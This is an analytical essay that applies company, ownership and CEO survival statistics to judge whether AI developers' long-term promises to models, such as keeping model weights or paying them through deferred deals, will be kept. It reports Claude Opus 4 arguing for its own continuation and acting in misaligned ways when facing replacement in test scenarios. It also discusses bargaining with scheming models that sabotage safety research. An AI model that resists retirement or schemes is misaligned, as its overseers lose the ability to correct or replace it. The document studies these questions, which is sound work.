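# How long companies, their owners and their chief executives last, and what this means for promises made to AI models

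## Promises to AI models and how to measure whether a promisor lasts

Some AI developers have begun to make promises to their models. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and the model can be run again years later only if someone still has a copy of them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep them "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

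Anthropic made its promises because retiring a model can do harm. Some users prefer an old model to its successor, and researchers want old models for comparison. Models might also have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of its reasons. Another reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, and it turned to misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with its developer's intentions) when the testers left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will resist retirement less if retirement gives them less cause for concern.

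Anthropic describes the promise as a small, low-cost first step. Serving models to the public is the expensive part, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models offered, so the company still retires them. When it retires a model, it interviews the model about its development and use, records any preferences the model expresses, and keeps the record with the weights. It does not commit to acting on those preferences.

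Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole procedure. Anthropic released it in March 2024 and retired it on January 5, 2026. The public normally loses access to a retired model while the company keeps the weights internally, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. But paying users can still talk to Opus 3, and developers can get access on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Opus 3 had asked in its interview for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic also gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, to run for at least three months. Anthropic has not promised other models continued public access or a newsletter, but it has promised to store the weights of all of them.

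Opus 3 was in regular service for 22 months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists the earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2 as November 9, 2027, a year after its release. If models keep leaving service this quickly, nearly all of the time the promise covers will come after a model is retired, when few customers have a reason to care whether the company still has the files.

The promise, by its own terms, ends with the company. If Anthropic shut down and somebody then erased the weights, nobody would have broken the promise, because it would already have lapsed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, suggested in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over preserving the weights until they are safe to release. Other critics want more than storage. Starlight (2026), writing for the research lab Anima Labs in *Model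 deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, says that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired, and objects to how developers retire them.

### Deals that pay a model later

Researchers have proposed promises that would require much more of the promisor, the person or organisation making the promise. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris set out the main version in *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A "schemer" is a model that pursues its own goals while pretending to go along with its developer. An early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of winning significant control over the future for itself, and can expect a more capable model to replace it soon. Because its alternatives are poor, it might accept payment for revealing how it is misaligned, stopping its sabotage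 of safety research or pointing out security holes.

The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. Most of the money would sit in escrow, perhaps for a long time. The delay is deliberate, because today's developers often cannot tell whether a model has kept its side of the bargain. The plan assumes that later researchers will be able to settle the question using stored records and better tools for reading a model's motives. The model, or whoever acts for it, could spend the full sum only after that. In an example from *A very simple model of AI dealmaking*, the model works honestly from 2026 to 2030, humans check its conduct in 2099, and they pay in 2100.

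To examine whether a model should believe a developer's promises, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris borrow a classification from the political scientist James Fearon. In 1995 he asked why rational states go to war when a settlement would leave both better off. His three explanations are that each side may hide what it knows, the thing in dispute may be hard to divide, or one side may be unable to bind itself to the terms. Redwood Research treats the third as the central bottleneck for deals with AIs. A developer that has already received a model's help can keep the money it promised in return.

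A more generous offer can make up for some doubt. *A very simple model of AI dealmaking* represents the AI's trust as t, the probability it assigns to humans trying to honour the deal, provided they are still in control and judge that the AI complied. If the AI weighs payoffs only by their probability, a promise of 100 units at t = 0.5 is worth 50 to it, so the developer has to offer twice as much as it would if the AI trusted it completely. At t = 0.1, the developer has to offer ten times as much. This works only up to a point, because an implausibly large offer is itself a reason for suspicion.

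An AI cannot sue over a broken promise, because it is not a legal person. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) offers a way round this that came out of a discussion with Professor Gabriel Weil. The developer signs ordinary contracts with several people the model trusts. Each of them agrees to recommend publicly that the model work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay each of them if the model turns out to have been safe and useful over a fixed term, say 2026 to 2028. Each person separately promises the model to spend the money as it asks. Courts would enforce the contracts, since the parties are people or companies, but not the promises to the model. The model could spread its risk over several people and countries.

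The scheme moves part of the burden from a company to individuals. In the discussion under the post, Nardo wrote that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, more than from any legal or cryptographic device. But the developer must still exist and have the money when payment is due. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI governance, asked in the same discussion what would stop the developer from bankrupting its human counterparties or quietly settling with them, and whether the scheme needed compulsory insurance or escrow. Stephen Fowler rejected the whole approach, arguing that bargaining with a misaligned system gives it one more way to manipulate people and that no major government would tolerate it.

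Lukas Finnveden starts from a different weakness, which is that a model has good reason to think any offer is another test. Developers control what it remembers and sees, and they routinely test it with invented situations. Potham (2026) notes in *Making Credible Deals With AI* that the developer could have made up the foundation's website and forged the PDF of the signed contract. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden proposes three rules for companies. They should never deceive a model about deals. They should agree on a string of text and never lie to a model when that string is present. And they should compensate models that are harmed by helping, which means keeping the weights, and ideally the prompts, until somebody can work out what is owed. Finnveden wants companies to announce these rules publicly, partly because going back on them would then be embarrassing,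 and partly because a later model may find the public discussion in its training data and judge it too large to be fake.

A company that took this advice might still promise little. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* is a sample policy from a research organisation, written for an imaginary developer. It has the developer save the weights of all deployed models, and it states that no law protects AI systems from fraud. The developer intends to provide compensation if it can do so without significant harm to its other interests, but the policy states that firm commitments on this are not yet possible.

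A model considering such an offer may doubt both whether the offer is real and whether anyone will honour it later. Honesty rules deal mainly with the first doubt. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* lists, among the risks for the AI, that humans cannot bind themselves or their successors once incentives change. But it disputes that credibility deserves most of the attention, arguing that the gains from a deal may be small to begin with and that the AI's own promises may be unreliable. It prefers deals that both sides can complete soon, and Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* similarly favours small regular payments that build up a track record. A promise that runs for decades, however, depends heavily on what happens to the promisor, and the histories of other companies offer some evidence about that.

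### What can change while a promise is outstanding

A company's promise depends on its legal entity, its owner, its leader and a willingness to keep the promise. These can change at different times.

The legal entity owes the promise, and it can go bankrupt, dissolve itself or merge into another company. Anthropic's wording does not specify whether "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" continues after a merger into a buyer.

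A company's owner can change while the company keeps its name, contracts and servers. When the power to direct the company passes to somebody new, lawyers call this a change of control. Ownership can also change in smaller ways. By late October 2026 Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document a US company uses to register shares for sale to the public (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). A listing need not transfer control, but it brings in shareholders who had no part in the promise.

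A new chief executive inherits the company's debts and contracts, but a promise that no court will enforce depends on whether the person in charge thinks it worth keeping.

The remaining factor is willingness, which can disappear even if nothing else changes. In a bad year, the same chief executive, under the same owners, may decide that storing forty obsolete models is a waste of money. But an entirely new management may keep the promise out of habit or to protect the company's reputation.

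Researchers have used business registers, stock exchange records and announcements of executive departures to count what happened to large numbers of entities, owners and leaders. Nobody has a comparable count of willingness to keep promises. Survival statistics can therefore only set an upper limit on the chance of a committed promisor, meaning one that still exists, or has a successor that took over the promise, and is still willing to keep it. How far the actual chance falls below that limit is a matter of judgement.

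The chances for each layer can be multiplied together only if the layers are independent. Suppose that over ten years a company has an 80% chance of keeping its owner and a 60% chance of keeping its chief executive. If the two were independent, the chance of keeping both would be 48%. If every new owner dismissed the chief executive, the chance of keeping both would be 60%, because every company that kept its chief executive would also have kept its owner.

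### Following 100 companies

A cohort is a group that is fixed at the start and followed over time. Suppose a cohort of 100 companies loses 6% of its remaining members each year. Six companies drop out in the first year, leaving 94, and 6% of those 94 drop out in the second, leaving about 88. After t years, 100 × 0.94^t companies remain, which is about 54 after ten years, 29 after twenty and 16 after thirty. The loss over ten years is about 46 companies rather than 60 because the 6% applies to a smaller group each year.

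The 6% is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a company still present drops out. Real companies disappear on any day of the year, so statisticians usually let the risk run continuously. Divide the year into n equal parts and give each part a risk of h/n. The share that survives t years is (1 − h/n)^(nt), and as n grows this approaches

S(t) = exp(−ht).

This is the survival curve for a constant hazard h. If exactly 6% are lost in a year, exp(−h) = 0.94, so h = −ln 0.94 = 0.0619. Using h = 0.06 gives 55 survivors after ten years instead of 54, and the difference hardly matters for rates this low.

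The half-life is the time after which half the cohort has gone. Setting exp(−ht) = 1/2 gives t = ln 2/h, here 0.693/0.0619, or 11.2 years. The mean lifetime is longer, 1/h or about 16 years, because a few companies last very long and pull the average up. The same formula converts a half-life into a hazard. If half of a cohort is left after twenty years, the average hazard was ln 2/20, or about 3.5% a year, which can be compared with the result of a study that ran for only five years. At 6% a year, about one of the 100 companies would last from 2026 to the payment date of 2100 in the example above.

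All this assumes a constant hazard, but in a mixed group the hazard falls over time even if no company changes. Suppose 50 of the 100 companies face a risk of 2% a year and the other 50 a risk of 10%. Six still drop out in the first year, but the higher-risk companies tend to fail sooner, so the lower-risk ones make up a growing share of the survivors. After ten years 58 remain, close to the earlier 54. After thirty years 29 remain, nearly twice the earlier 16, and by then the group loses only about 2.6% a year. Anyone who extrapolates a short record over thirty years can expect a similar error, which makes the forecast too pessimistic for the group as a whole. The difficulty in forecasting for a single company is knowing which half it belongs to.

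Lifespans are also harder to average than they look. Suppose an observer follows the original 100 companies for ten years and then stops. By then 46 have gone. The other 54 are still alive, so their lifespans are incomplete, which statisticians call censoring. Averaging only the finished lifespans gives about four and a half years, when the true mean is sixteen. Counting the survivors as if they had all died on the last day raises the figure only to seven and a half. The observer can avoid this error by dividing the number of exits by the total time at risk. The 100 companies lived through about 746 company-years, so 46 exits make 6.2% a year, which is the hazard that produced the data. This method includes the survivors' years without requiring a guess about when those companies will end.

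Measures of how long companies last can also mislead because companies disappear in more than one way. Suppose the 6% lost each year consists of 4% that other firms acquire and 2% that fail. These are competing risks, so an observer sees only whichever happens first to each company. Over thirty years, 84 of the 100 companies disappear, 56 by acquisition and 28 by failure. Without acquisitions, about 45 would fail if the 2% rate stayed the same, because some of the acquired firms would have failed later. The mean age at failure is even more misleading. It is about sixteen years, the same as the mean age at acquisition, although a 2% annual risk of failure alone would give a mean life of about fifty years. The failure rate might also change without acquisitions, since some firms sell themselves because they are about to fail.

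For a promise to a model, the split between acquisition and failure can matter more than the total exit rate. If buyers never take over the promises of the companies they acquire, the full 6% annual exit rate applies, and 54 of 100 promises still bind somebody after ten years and 16 after thirty. If buyers always take them over, and then run the same risk of failure themselves, only the 2% annual failure rate applies, and 82 promises still bind somebody after ten years and 55 after thirty.

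## New US businesses and North American listed companies

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has followed every yearly cohort of new business establishments since 1994, each numbering half a million or more. An establishment is a workplace, usually at a single address, such as a shop, factory or office. A separate study by four researchers followed more than 26,000 companies listed on North American stock markets. The workplaces became less likely to close as they aged, whereas the listed companies disappeared at a nearly constant rate whatever their age. The difference between these patterns matters little for a promisor over ten years but a good deal over thirty.

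### New workplaces since 1994

In the year to March 1994, 569,419 establishments opened in the United States. A year later, 79.6% were still open, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018). About half lasted five years and a third lasted ten. Later cohorts have survived at almost the same rates. The Bureau found that 79.6% of the establishments that opened in 2013 survived one year and 34.7% survived ten.

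The newest national figures run to March 2025. In *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, the loan marketplace LendingTree calculated from the Bureau's tables that 77.9% of the newest cohort had survived one year, 51.4% of the 2020 cohort had survived five years, and 34.7% of the 2015 cohort had survived ten. Rim reported in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (2025) that about 13% of businesses in the earliest cohorts, the only cohorts old enough to show this, lasted thirty years.

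The 1994 cohort gives the longest record:

| Age | Share still open | Average yearly loss since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| 5 years | 49.6% | 11.1% |
| 10 years | 33.6% | 7.5% |
| 15 years | 25.5% | 5.4% |
| 20 years | 20.3% | 4.4% |
| 23 years | 18.0% | 4.0% |

The share of remaining businesses lost each year fell by four fifths in two decades. The cohort shrank from 25.5% of its original number in 2009 to 18.0% in 2017, an average loss of 4.3% a year. (The Bureau's first count, in 2010, put the 2009 figure at 26%.) If the cohort lost 4% a year for seven more years, 13.5% would remain after thirty years, which agrees with Rim's figure.

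The cohort lost an average of 13% a year over its first five years. A forecast made in 1999 from that rate would have had only 1.5% reaching thirty years, which would have been far too low. In other cohorts, the yearly loss rate also fell with age. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, reports that on average from 1994 to 2022, 69.5% of establishments that reached five years went on to reach ten, and 76.1% of those that reached ten went on to reach fifteen.

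An AI developer that makes a promise in 2026 has usually been in business for some years, so older establishments are a better comparison than new ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The role of younger and older business establishments* (2010) includes data on the 4.9 million establishments that were at least a year old in March 1994. The group shrank by 6.8% in the following year and by 3.8% in the year to March 2008. After fifteen years, 46% were left, compared with 26% of new establishments. In March 2025, establishments from before March 1993 still made up 14% of the country's 9.3 million, according to Grimoldby's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (2026). That is about 1.3 million, or roughly a quarter of the original group after 31 years, which is about twice the share of new establishments that last thirty years.

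The state of the economy also affects how long businesses last. Jeanfreau (2025), in *Establishment Turnover in Utah*, compared Utah businesses that started in 2004, 2008 and 2017. After five years, 42.4% of the 2008 group were still open, compared with 49.2% of the 2004 group and 51.0% of the 2017 group. The recession hurt older businesses too. The group that started in 1994 lost 6.3% of its remaining businesses in the year to March 2009, up from 5.2% the year before.

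The pandemic did not have the same effect. Axios (2025) reported that 51.6% of US establishments that opened in the year to March 2019 lasted five years, and Rim writes that businesses started in 2018 and 2019 had the best five-year survival on record. Emergency loans, government stimulus and cheap borrowing may have helped them. The next cohorts may do worse. In Florida, five-year survival fell from 49.4% for establishments that opened in the year to March 2020 to 45.2% for those that opened the following year, according to WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026). Such differences of several percentage points are small compared with the gap between new and established workplaces.

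These are counts of workplaces, though headlines often treat them as counts of companies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions* explains that when a chain opens a branch, the Bureau records a birth, although the company has only expanded. When the branch shuts, the Bureau records a closure, although the company may be thriving. For a business with one location, the two counts are the same. Jeanfreau points out that the data also leave out establishments that close before their first March, so a café that opens in May and closes in December never appears. True survival from the opening day must therefore be lower than the published rates.

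Most of these businesses are also tiny. The 1994 cohort started with an average of 7.3 employees per establishment, and Florida's 2021 cohort with 3.7. The industry that sounds closest to AI, which the Bureau calls "information", covers publishing and other cultural products as well as data processing. Of the information establishments born in 2013, 29.1% lasted ten years, compared with 34.7% of all establishments born that year. Most of this gap opened before the fifth year. Among establishments that reached their fifth year, 66% in information reached their tenth, compared with 69% overall.

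### Listed companies from 1950 to 2009

Madeleine Daepp, Marcus Hamilton, Geoffrey West and Luís Bettencourt counted companies instead of workplaces in *The mortality of companies* (2015). They used Compustat, a database of company accounts that the financial firm Standard & Poor's compiles. It held 28,853 publicly traded companies for 1950 to 2009, mostly North American, with some foreign companies whose shares also trade in the United States. The researchers dropped 2,292 that never reported any sales, which left 26,561.

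The paper dates a company's birth to the first year it reported sales in the database, and its death to the year it stopped. If a company stopped reporting for a few years and then resumed, the paper adds the separate periods together. A company's age is therefore roughly the time it has spent on the stock market. A manufacturer that listed its shares forty years after its founding starts at age zero, as does a three-year-old software firm that listed in the same month.

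Death, on this definition, is anything that ends the sales reports:

| Cause of death | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| Merger or acquisition | 45.1% |
| Other | 28.0% |
| Unlisted | 15.2% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% |
| Liquidation | 3.5% |
| Privatisation | 2.8% |
| Reverse acquisition, leveraged buyout, new format (0.4% each) | 1.2% |

Bankruptcy and liquidation make up only 8% of the deaths. The "other" and "unlisted" categories, another 43%, may include more failures, so the true share of failures is between 8% and about half. Mergers and acquisitions are the largest known cause, and they usually leave a successor that could take over a promise. The study's survival rates therefore understate the chance that anyone remains to keep a promise. They are closer to the chance that the original company is still independent and publicly traded.

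Almost no companies die in the database's first twenty years, and every company present in 1950 lasted at least 19 years, although real companies were failing and merging throughout that time. The most likely explanation is survivorship bias, meaning that the early records mainly cover companies that lasted. Daepp and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only data from 1975 to 2009.

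In both versions, companies disappeared at roughly the same rate whatever their age. This held in every large business sector, in cohorts from different years, and for mergers and other deaths separately, though at slightly different rates for those two. The researchers infer that a company is about as likely to be bought late in its life as early on. They summarise the result as a half-life of about ten years, although their four estimates run from 7.0 to 11.9 years. Each estimate has a narrow margin of error, so the spread comes from how the methods treat companies still alive in 2009.

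The lowest figure, 7.0 years, corresponds to a hazard of 9.9% a year and is based only on companies that were born and died within the period of observation. It leaves out the 6,873 companies still reporting sales at the end, including many of the longest-lived. The researchers recognised that the result was too low. Half of the companies born in 1975 took almost twelve years to disappear, and leaving out those that survived to 2009 shortened that time by more than two years.

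The highest figure, 11.9 years, comes from dividing deaths by company-years, as in the earlier example of 100 companies. This gives a death rate of 5.8% a year for the full data and 5.1% for 1975 to 2009. The method accounts for survivors properly, but it assumes that the hazard is constant.

The other two estimates drop that assumption. The Kaplan–Meier method calculates the risk of disappearing at each year of age and multiplies the yearly chances of survival. Suppose 5 of 100 companies disappear in their first year and the records of another 15 stop at the end of it. Those 15 count in the first year but not the second, which leaves 80 under observation. If 4 of the 80 disappear in the second year, the estimated chance of surviving both years is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The Nelson–Aalen method instead adds the yearly risks, here 0.05 + 0.05, and converts the sum into a survival rate of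 exp(−0.10), again about 90%. After fitting smooth curves to the results, Daepp and colleagues obtained half-lives of 10.5 years with the first method and 10.8 with the second.

### From ten years to a hundred

The Kaplan–Meier curves can be worked out for any number of years t. The share of companies that survive is

S(t) = 0.075 + 0.925 exp(−0.074t)

for the full data, and

S(t) = 0.235 + 0.765 exp(−0.090t)

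for 1975 to 2009. In each formula the second term shrinks towards zero as the years pass, but the first term stays the same. The curve therefore levels off at a plateau, of 7.5% in one case and 23.5% in the other. Taken literally, that share of companies would never disappear.

| Assumption | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 10% a year | 37% | 5% | 0.005% |
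| Constant hazard of 5.8% a year | 56% | 18% | 0.3% |
| Kaplan–Meier fit, full data | 52% | 18% | 8% |
| Kaplan–Meier fit, 1975–2009 | 55% | 29% | 24% |

Daepp and colleagues used the first row to look a century ahead. At 10% a year, about one company in 22,000 reaches its hundredth year. They reasoned that if the world had 100 million companies, 4,500 would last a hundred years and none would last two hundred. They acknowledged that this may conflict with the existence of many centuries-old companies in Japan and Europe. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, reputedly the oldest company in the world, dated from 578 and went into liquidation only in 2006.

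The extrapolation is too pessimistic even on the study's own evidence. Its 10% rate is close to the 9.9% estimate that leaves out surviving companies. At the 5.8% rate, which includes them, about 3 companies in 1,000 would reach age 100, over sixty times as many as the extrapolation gives.

The plateau makes an even larger difference. The researchers needed it to make the curve fit, and set it equal to the share of companies still alive when observation ended. They took the need for a plateau as a sign that more companies live to a great age than would under a constant hazard. With a plateau, the hazard for the whole group falls over time. In the fit for 1975 to 2009, it falls from 6.9% a year to 1.6% by the thirtieth year. In the full-data fit, it falls from 6.8% to 4.2%. A mixture of fragile and durable companies, as in the earlier example, would produce this pattern.

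Using these curves for ten or even thirty years doesn't require a belief in immortal companies, because the data cover those ages. Beyond that, the curves are guesswork. A record from 1975 to 2009 contains no life longer than 35 years, and only 160 companies in the whole database reported sales for all sixty years. The payment in 2100 described earlier requires the promisor to last 74 years. Under the four assumptions, the chance of that ranges from 1 in 1,600 to almost 1 in 4.

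Even the 29% for thirty years is probably too high. The data for 1975 to 2009 include 14,268 complete lifespans and 11,626 incomplete ones, but only 6,873 companies were still alive at the end. Most of the other 4,753 must already have existed in 1975 and disappeared later. The totals suggest that the researchers counted these companies as incomplete records rather than deaths, which would overstate survival. The full-data fit also overstates survival, because it includes the early decades, when almost no companies die. The 18% may therefore also be somewhat high as an estimate of how many listed companies stay independent and listed for thirty years.

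### Does a company become safer with age?

Researchers have several theories about how a company's age might affect its risk of failing. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that young organisations are the most vulnerable, an idea later writers call the liability of newness. A new company still has to learn skills and build relationships with customers and suppliers, and it is usually small. Studies of US manufacturing plants and of Argentine and Irish newspapers support this view.

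Among West German businesses, by contrast, Brüderl and Schüssler found in 1990 that the risk was low just after founding, rose as the company used up its starting capital, and declined later. This pattern is called the liability of adolescence. Other researchers expect the risk to rise with age. One explanation, the liability of senescence, is that a company accumulates rules and outdated relationships until it can no longer change easily. A related one, the liability of obsolescence, is that it becomes very good at serving a market that then disappears. The economist Alex Coad has argued that all of these patterns are small departures from a risk that barely depends on age.

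Each claim predicts a different curve, so they can be tested. Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda (2020) tested them in *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years in market*, using US Census Bureau data on 21.7 million establishments. They followed 35 yearly cohorts, born from 1977 to 2011, through their first five years. They analysed each cohort separately, which avoided averaging businesses born in good times with those born in bad times. They fitted nine mathematical models, some with a falling hazard and others with a constant, rising or humped one. The risk generally fell with age, as the liability of newness predicts, although in some years it rose during the first months. In the 2011 cohort, about 19% of establishments closed in the first year, and about 10% of those that reached the fifth year closed during it.

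Among the listed companies, by contrast, Daepp and colleagues found fewer deaths in the first few years after a company entered the market than a constant hazard would produce, which is some evidence for a liability of adolescence. They suggest two reasons. A company that sells shares to the public receives a large sum of money, which can keep it going for years. The weakest companies also never reach the stock market, so most of the early failures happen before the count begins.

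The second reason explains much of the conflict between the two sets of results. The Bureau starts counting within a year of a workplace hiring its first employee, while Daepp and colleagues start when a company is successful enough to list. The results are similar if the Bureau's count starts later. Of the 1994 establishments that reached five years, 51% were still open ten years after that, and the Kaplan–Meier fits for listed companies give 52% and 55% over ten years. The match is partly luck, because most of the known deaths among listed companies were mergers, while the Bureau counted workplaces that stopped employing people. But it suggests that a ten-year survival rate of a little over half is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary established business.

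The hazard can fall with age even if companies do not learn to survive. In the earlier example of 50 safe and 50 risky companies, it fell through sorting alone. It also falls in the model in *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010), where every firm faces the same constant background risk but also has to close if its size drops below a minimum. A firm that tends to grow moves away from that minimum over the years, until only the background risk remains. Sorting can also hide ageing, because if weak companies drop out quickly enough, the hazard for the group can fall even while every surviving company is slowly becoming more rigid. The data therefore do not show whether individual companies deteriorate with age.

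In that model size protects a firm, and Daepp and colleagues did find a clear positive correlation between a company's size at birth and its lifespan. The Bureau's figures are consistent with this. By 2017 only 18% of the 1994 establishments were left, but they employed 56% as many people as the whole cohort had at the start, an average of 22.7 each. The Bureau says this may be because survivors grow and because small establishments are more likely to close, but its figures do not separate the two effects. Neither source shows how much size protects a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The fate of earlier industrial giants is better evidence for that.

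Anthropic started only in 2021 and has filed to list its shares. If the hazard for listed companies is 5.8% a year at every age, Anthropic's chance of surviving its first ten years after listing is 56%, the same as the chance that a company listed for 50 years survives the next ten. Its youth would therefore be no reason to trust its promises less. But if it survived to 2036, its chance of surviving another ten years would still be 56%, so a model could not treat a long record as a sign that the company had become safer.

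If the hazard falls with age, each year of survival makes the rest of a long promise more credible. A model that doubts a thirty-year promise in 2026 might reasonably accept a twenty-year one from the same company in 2036. The liability of adolescence is a reason for more caution about the next few years. AI developers have raised very large sums from investors, and a company with that much money can survive for a while even if its business does not work. Its survival so far is weak evidence about what will happen once it has spent the money.

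## How US listed companies disappear: mergers, failures and buyouts

Daepp and colleagues had no clear cause for 43% of the company deaths they counted. Stock exchange records have fewer gaps. The Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP), which keeps a database of US share prices, gives a cause code to each delisting, when a company's shares stop trading on an exchange. *Birth, Death, and Wealth Creation* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2023), written for the investment bank Morgan Stanley, sorts the delistings from 1976 to 2022 by cause. Mergers made up 58% of them. Another 39% were "for cause", meaning the company went bankrupt or fell short of the exchange's rules, and in the remaining 3% the company chose to leave.

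Mauboussin and Callahan followed the method of *The U.S. Listing Gap* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2015), which counted 17,303 delistings from 1975 to 2012, of which 9,749 were mergers, 7,120 were for cause and 434 were voluntary. The paper left out foreign companies, investment trusts and companies that only moved to another exchange, which affects the split. Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio used the exchanges' own lists, which include all three groups, and found a third more delistings for 1995 to 2005, almost half of them involuntary.

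### The chance of an acquisition in ten or thirty years

Mergers removed an average of 4.6% of listed companies a year from 1976 to 2022. If mergers were 58% of all exits, then about 7.9% of listed companies left the market each year, including about 3.1% delisted for cause and about 0.2% that delisted voluntarily.

About 7.9% of US listed companies leave the stock market each year, so 44% are still listed after ten years. Mergers account for 58% of the exits. Compounding the merger rate of 4.6% a year on its own gives a 38% chance of acquisition within ten years and 76% within thirty, but both figures are too high because they ignore companies that go bankrupt or leave in other ways before they can be acquired.

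| Outcome | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Still listed | 44% | 8% |
| Acquired | 33% | 53% |
| Delisted for cause | 22% | 36% |
| Delisted voluntarily | 2% | 3% |

(The first column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The true chance of acquisition is a little higher than shown, because this record doesn't include companies that were sold after losing their listing.

The share still listed after ten years is lower than the 52% to 56% that Daepp and colleagues' data imply. One likely reason is that they counted a company as alive for as long as it reported sales. Many delisted companies keep publishing accounts for years, according to *Most delistings aren't failures* (2026), a guide from edgar.tools, which sells software for reading US securities filings.

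The merger rate also varies widely, and was 2.0% in 1991 and 8.6% in 2000. A company has a 29% chance of being acquired within ten years at the average rates for 1975 to 1996, and a 38% chance at those for 1997 to 2012. Companies elsewhere are acquired less often. Doidge and colleagues calculated that 41 other countries would have had about 21,400 acquisitions of listed companies from 1997 to 2012 at the US rate, instead of 6,367.

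The two main risks, for-cause delisting and merger, change with company size in opposite directions. Doidge and colleagues compared the smallest fifth of companies with the largest fifth, allowing for profits, growth, industry and time since listing. Relative to the number that stayed listed, the smallest had about ten times as many for-cause delistings and about 30% fewer mergers. An AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars should therefore have a much lower than average risk of for-cause delisting. The merger result is harder to apply to such a developer, because the largest fifth contained well over a thousand companies, most of them small enough for many others to buy.

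*Are There Too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?* (Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues, 2025) extended the record to 2023. The total delisting rate passed 12% a year around 2000 but fell below 6% at its lowest in the 2010s, mainly because fewer companies were delisted for cause. The remaining companies were larger and older, and companies like that seldom fail an exchange's listing requirements. In 2022 and 2023, many companies that had listed during the boom of 2020 and 2021 did badly, and for-cause delistings overtook mergers.

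That reversal may already be over. Edgar.tools counted 917 notices removing securities from US exchanges in the year to June 2026. Excluding bonds and notes that had matured or been redeemed, about three quarters of the notices were for mergers or similar conversions and one quarter were for cause. These are counts of securities, and one company can have several. The worldwide pattern is similar. *Global delisting trends* (Liu, 2025) found that mergers and acquisitions caused more than 60% of delistings on 69 exchanges from 2010 to 2024, although about 30% of delistings in 2023 were involuntary.

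### Who is in charge afterwards

Most mergers are strategic, meaning one operating company buys another. The two boards agree on a price, the seller's shareholders vote on it, and at closing they exchange their shares for cash or shares in the buyer. The seller often continues as a subsidiary with its own name and contracts, but the buyer's board and chief executive control it. Shareholders have a strong reason to accept, because the median offer from 1985 to 2022 was 29% above the share price five days before the announcement.

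One sale can soon lead to another. *Die Another Day*, a 2015 report by Reeves and Pueschel from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), gives the example of DEC, a computer maker that Compaq bought in 1998. HP then bought Compaq in 2002. Anyone relying on a promise DEC made in 1997 would have been dealing with a third set of managers five years later.

Some mergers might really be failures, because a company close to losing its listing can sell itself first. Doidge and colleagues tested this with a model that uses a company's share price, recent returns, profits and size to predict whether it will leave through a merger or for cause. There were 4,786 mergers from 1997 to 2012, only 177 more than the model predicted. But the test probably misses some failing companies that were bought, because it uses the share price close to the delisting date. By then a takeover offer has usually raised the price,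 so a weak company looks healthier than it was.

In a private equity buyout, the buyer is an investment firm that manages money for pension funds and other investors. The firm sets up a shell company, which borrows much of the purchase price, usually against the target's future earnings, and buys all the target's shares. The firm then appoints the board. It often keeps the existing managers and gives them a stake in the result. Because its investors want their money back, the firm normally sells the company within several years, to another firm or on the stock market. A buyout therefore usually leads to at least two changes of control.

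Bankruptcy transfers control to creditors. Under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, the managers usually stay in place while a court shields the company from its lenders. The creditors then vote on a plan, which commonly cancels the old shares and gives the creditors new ones, which let them choose the board. If no plan succeeds, a trustee sells the assets and the company ends.

Failing an exchange's rules is much less drastic. The New York Stock Exchange requires a share price of at least $1, at least 400 shareholders, a market value of at least $15 million and accounts filed on time. A company that falls short usually gets a warning and time to recover. National Law Review (2025) reported that Nasdaq had warned 158 companies about their share price by April 21 of that year. Nasdaq changed its rules in 2025 to speed up delistings for low share prices, and by November it had proposed to speed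 them up further, according to *Delisting Notices* (2025). If the company doesn't recover, the exchange files a removal notice and trading there stops ten days later. The shares usually move to a less regulated market, and the company keeps the same shareholders and managers.

Mauboussin and Callahan estimate that about three quarters of for-cause delistings are bankruptcies, counting only companies with assets of at least $355 million in 2022 dollars. That looks too high. Their chart shows no more than 100 such bankruptcies in any year from 1980 to 2022, or at most 4,300 in total, but there had already been 7,120 for-cause delistings by 2012. Many of the companies in the for-cause row of the table above probably still existed after they left the exchange, though in poor condition.

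Voluntary delistings also leave the owners in place. Few are recorded, partly because of how they are classified. When managers take a company private by setting up a shell company to buy it, the database records a merger, as Stulz (2026) points out in *The listing gap*. Some recorded mergers therefore leave the same people in charge.

### The growth of private equity buyouts

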